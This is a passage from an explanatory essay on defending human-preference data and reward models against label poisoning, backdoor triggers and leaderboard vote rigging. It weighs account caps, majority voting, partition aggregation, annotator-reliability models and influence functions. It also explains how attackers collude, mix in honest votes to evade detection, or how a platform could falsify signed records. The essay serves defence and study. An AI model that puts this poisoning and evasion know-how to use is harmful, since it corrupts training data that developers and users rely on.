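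In their experiment without trusted data, the method stopped helping when 25% of the data was false. The follow-up also added a threshold to the version with trusted data, which deletes a source only if removing it improves accuracy by more than the average for honest data plus one standard deviation. If the effects of removing honest annotators follow a bell curve, about 16% of them (135 out of 850) would exceed this threshold by chance. Developers should therefore check a flagged person's labels before concluding that the person sabotaged the data.

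### Caps and repeated labels

A cap on labels per account limits an attacker even if nobody detects the attack. With a cap of 50, an attacker would need five accounts to submit the 212 false labels, and 43 to submit the roughly 2,130 that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's policy. But the developer would need at least 850 annotators to label all 42,500 comparisons, many more than the 20 or so who supplied most of Bai and colleagues' data.

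One person can easily open five accounts unless the developer makes each one costly. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, give the cost of an attack with N actions as

⌈N/m⌉ × (cost of an account) + N × (cost of an action) + (setup cost)

where m is the cap and ⌈N/m⌉ is the number of accounts, rounded up. If an account costs $5, the accounts for 212 labels cost $25. Halving the cap to 25 raises that only to $45, so checking that accounts belong to different people may do more good than lowering the cap.

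Repeated labelling makes each account less powerful. Suppose a share p of annotators are corrupt and always vote together. The developer assigns three annotators to each comparison at random and keeps the majority label. The attacker controls the label if at least two of the three are corrupt, which has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

| Corrupt annotators | Labels controlled, three votes | Labels controlled, five votes |
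|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0075% | 0.0001% |
| 5% | 0.725% | 0.116% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

If 5% of annotators are corrupt and three vote on each label, the attacker controls about 308 of 42,500 labels, which is more than 212. But annotators are assigned at random, so those labels would rarely concern the attacker's target. If 0.5% are corrupt, the attacker controls about three labels.

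Fake accounts quickly weaken this protection. If 850 honest people take part, an attacker needs 45 fake accounts to make up 5% of annotators and 213 to make up 20%. With that less than fivefold increase in accounts, the attacker controls 14 times as many labels.

Collusion is a bigger problem if annotators can choose their own tasks, because two corrupt accounts can then both label every comparison the attacker targets. Controlling 212 labels takes 424 votes, or nine accounts if each is capped at 50 votes. Repeated labelling then less than doubles the number of accounts needed.

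An attacker who writes the prompts can put the trigger in all 212 comparisons, whoever labels them. If three random annotators vote on each comparison and 5% of annotators are corrupt, corrupt annotators would hold the majority on only one or two. Most of the other labels would be honest evidence against the backdoor. But if the writer also gets one of the three votes, the attacker needs only one of the other two annotators to agree, and an honest annotator may do so by mistake. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, single annotators agreed with the researchers 72% of the time. If honest annotators independently pick the wrong reply 28% of the time, at least one of the two will give the attacker a majority in 48% of comparisons. Replacing the writer's vote with an honest one cuts the share of wrong majorities to about 19%, so a developer should keep people from labelling their own prompts.

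### Separate models for separate groups of annotators

Bagging trains models on different parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. If the parts don't overlap, this can provide a guarantee against false examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) assigns each training example to exactly one part by a fixed rule, so a false example can affect only one classifier. The margin of the vote then shows how many false examples the answer can withstand.

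Suppose 100 reward models compare two replies, and 70 prefer A while 30 prefer B. Each corrupted model can move one vote from A to B, which reduces A's lead by two. After 19 such changes A still leads by 51 to 49, and a twentieth produces a tie. A therefore still wins with up to 19 corrupted groups, or 20 if ties go to A.

Levine and Feizi divided the data by example, which protects poorly against an annotator who supplies many labels. If the developer assigned comparisons to 100 groups at random, 212 with false labels would reach about 88 groups on average. Putting all of each annotator's comparisons in the same group would limit five accounts to at most five groups, however many false labels they supplied. An attacker would then need about 22 accounts on average to reach 20 groups.

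*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee can also cover backdoors, but only if the trigger has no effect on models trained without poisoned data. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger, because the models vote on each prompt as it arrives. A guaranteed answer can still be wrong, as with the proofs for decision trees.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, since each of the 100 models would learn from about 425 comparisons. In Levine and Feizi's tests, at least half of the predictions on handwritten digits were correct and provably withstood more than 500 added or deleted images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs, that number fell to nine. When they assumed that only labels could be false, every classifier could learn from all the images without their labels, and at least half of the CIFAR-10 predictions were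 correct and withstood more than 300 flipped labels. Reward models might benefit similarly from starting with the same language model.

Because honest preferences are hard to predict, votes will often be close and the guarantees will be small. Training a policy also requires a score rather than a vote. A developer could put the 100 scores on a common scale and use their median. If fewer than half of the models are corrupted, the median stays between the lowest and highest honest scores.

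### Rating annotators and their labels

A developer can give less weight to unreliable sources instead of deleting them. A simple model multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number for each annotator. The number is high for someone who follows the shared preferences closely, zero for someone who guesses and negative for someone who reverses them. This model can't represent a backdoor attacker, who reverses preferences only when the trigger is present, because it uses the same number for all of an annotator's labels.

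Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, give each annotator a table showing the probability of each answer (A, B or a tie) for each possible true preference. Their program estimates the true preferences from everyone's answers, then updates the tables to fit those estimates, and repeats both steps until the results settle. An annotator's reliability is the average probability of giving the correct answer.

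This requires several people to label the same comparisons, and it can fail if colluding accounts outnumber honest annotators on some subject. The program may then treat the false answer as the true preference and rate the honest annotators as unreliable.

An annotator can also hide false labels by mixing them with honest work. If honest annotators are correct 72% of the time, someone who reverses 212 of their 1,700 labels will be correct 66.5% of the time. Two honest annotators could easily differ by that much. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that standard methods of monitoring annotators fail because people really differ and no comparison has a known correct label.

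After estimating reliability, Huang, Zong and colleagues give each comparison a training weight of

(tanh(s/λ) + 1) / 2

where s is 1 if the reliable annotators all agree and 0 if they divide evenly, and λ is a setting. The weight never falls below one half, even for a completely disputed comparison. The method therefore reduces the influence of disputed labels only moderately, which also protects honest minorities from losing their influence altogether.

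BoostIn estimates how much each training label in a boosted ensemble affects the loss on a chosen validation set, and influence functions do the same for neural networks. This approximates Baracaldo and colleagues' test without retraining the model for every source. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tried influence functions on an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 15,000 comparisons. Before training, they flipped 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers in one test and 4.2% to favour flattering answers in another.

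The method ranked a randomly chosen flipped label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflipped one 80% of the time in the length test and 71% in the flattery test, compared with about 60% for other ranking methods. The researchers then applied the length test to the original data, with no added flips. People who checked the 100 most suspicious labels judged 47 wrong, 38 correct and 15 ties. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 wrong. The ranking is useful for choosing which labels to recheck, but deleting everything it flags would remove many good ones.

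Min, Lee and colleagues ranked comparisons rather than annotators. Their ranking would be more powerful if each label carried a code for the annotator who gave it, because the influence scores could then be averaged by annotator. If the scores of true and false labels follow two bell curves of equal width, an 80% success rate means that false labels score about 1.2 standard deviations higher on average. An annotator who gave 50 labels, all false, would have an average score about 8.4 standard errors above normal, which is too high to mistake for chance. If only five of the 50 were false, the average would be about 0.84 standard errors above normal, which often happens by chance. Averaging by annotator therefore exposes someone who always lies far more easily than someone who lies occasionally.

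The validation set matters here as much as the trusted test did in Baracaldo and colleagues' method. For the length test, the researchers used validation pairs in which the better answer was short. As few as 50 pairs were enough, but pairs from a different dataset lowered the 80% figure to 62%.

The same scores can help correct annotators who have misunderstood the task. In a simulation, Min, Lee and colleagues used them to adjust how a non-expert weighed qualities such as correctness and length, and agreement with an expert rose by 15.8%.

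### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models, shows how these limits might work on a live preference platform. A user enters a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site combines the votes using the Bradley–Terry model. Three studies used past votes to simulate attacks without changing the live ranking. When the first study appeared, the site's operators knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking.

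Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that an attacker could recognise a chosen model's replies more than 95% of the time and vote for it whenever it appeared. Raising the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 votes. The site chooses which models reply, so the attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts to cast them. The attack therefore needs 63 accounts if each is limited to 50 votes, but 4,120 if each is limited to 50 prompts. A platform that assigns comparisons at random should limit how many each person can view, as well as how many they can label.

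*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed how an attacker could avoid wasting those prompts. Bradley–Terry scores depend on one another, so a vote between two other models can also help the target by lowering its rivals' scores. In simulations with 1.7 million past votes, 20,000 new votes raised the target by about four places on average when the attacker voted only on the target, and by about ten when the attacker also used votes between other models.

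Both studies tested whether a user's votes differed too much from those of ordinary users, which helped only against careless attackers. In Min, Pang and colleagues' study, when the attacker mixed in some ordinary votes, detection fell to 20%, while the gain in rank shrank by less than 15%. Discarding votes that contradicted the existing ranking reduced a gain of about ten places to six or seven. Min, Pang and colleagues also note that using several accounts weakens any test that checks one user at a time. Huang, Nasr and colleagues conclude that a well-funded attacker could hire people to vote, so the realistic aim is to make attacks expensive. They estimate that an attack would cost about $440 without defences. Requiring a new prompt every time would add about $2.20 per action, or roughly $450,000 for 206,000 prompts.

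Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, found a way to raise a model's rank using only votes that reflect real preferences. To a dataset of about 100,000 votes, they added up to 10,000 existing comparisons in the language where the target model did best. This raised some models by as many as 15 places. Rating the annotators would not expose the method, because they would all be reliable. A record of who wrote each prompt might reveal it, if a few accounts supplied most of the prompts in one language. The researchers also suggest giving equal weight to different groups of prompts.

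They found that the number of manipulated votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the dataset's size, as the linear theory predicts when honest comparisons contradict the attack. These vote counts don't apply to reward models, since a ranking has only one score per competitor and can't contain a trigger. The evidence about accounts, limits and detection is more relevant, because a company that trains on user votes faces the same problems.

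### When the platform keeps the records

All of these defences assume that the records are accurate, but a dishonest training platform like the one Entezami and Naseh describe could falsify them. That platform flips labels only if its classifier finds enough comparisons about the attacker's chosen topic, so a customer who first tests the platform on an unrelated dataset would find nothing wrong.

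About a quarter of the experiment's 6,192 comparisons contained hate speech, so flipping the labels on a quarter of those meant changing roughly 390 labels. The researchers report that this was enough to noticeably change the behaviour of small language models.

If the platform creates the provenance records and holds the signing keys, it can flip a label and sign the false version, and the signature will be valid. If annotators or customers signed the labels with their own keys, a change to the stored data would be detectable, but the platform could still keep the signed file and train on an altered copy. To detect this, the customer would have to train a second reward model with independent software and compare the two, especially on the subjects that matter most. An outside auditor with access to the training computers could also check the software and data directly.

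### Privacy and honest minorities

Annotator codes create risks for annotators. Someone's labels on religion, politics or health can reveal their views, and a code that stays the same across many tasks makes that person easier to identify. Huang, Nasr and colleagues also warn that people may use a voting site differently once they have to log in. A developer could limit these risks by using a new code for each dataset, storing the list that matches codes to names separately, and deleting that list after the investigation period. But changing codes makes it harder to notice someone who attacks several datasets.

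Checks on individual annotators can also remove honest people with unusual preferences. Baracaldo and colleagues' method may delete a minority's labels if the trusted test reflects only the majority's views, because those labels lower accuracy on the test. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

Majority voting filters out honest minority preferences along with an attacker's labels. If 5% of annotators sincerely prefer B, three-person majorities will choose B in only 0.725% of comparisons. If 10% do, majorities will choose B in 2.8%, and the Bradley–Terry lead for A will grow from 2.2 to about 3.5. Training on all three votes would preserve the minority's share, but also an attacker's 5% share. A developer could store every vote and use the majority only to decide which comparisons to investigate.

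The detergent shop doesn't need customers' names for this investigation. If a payment company confirms that the 30 codes belong to 30 different buyers, the shop has good reason to keep the preference. If all 30 codes lead to one payment account, the shop has good reason to remove those labels and keep the five honest wins from other customers.
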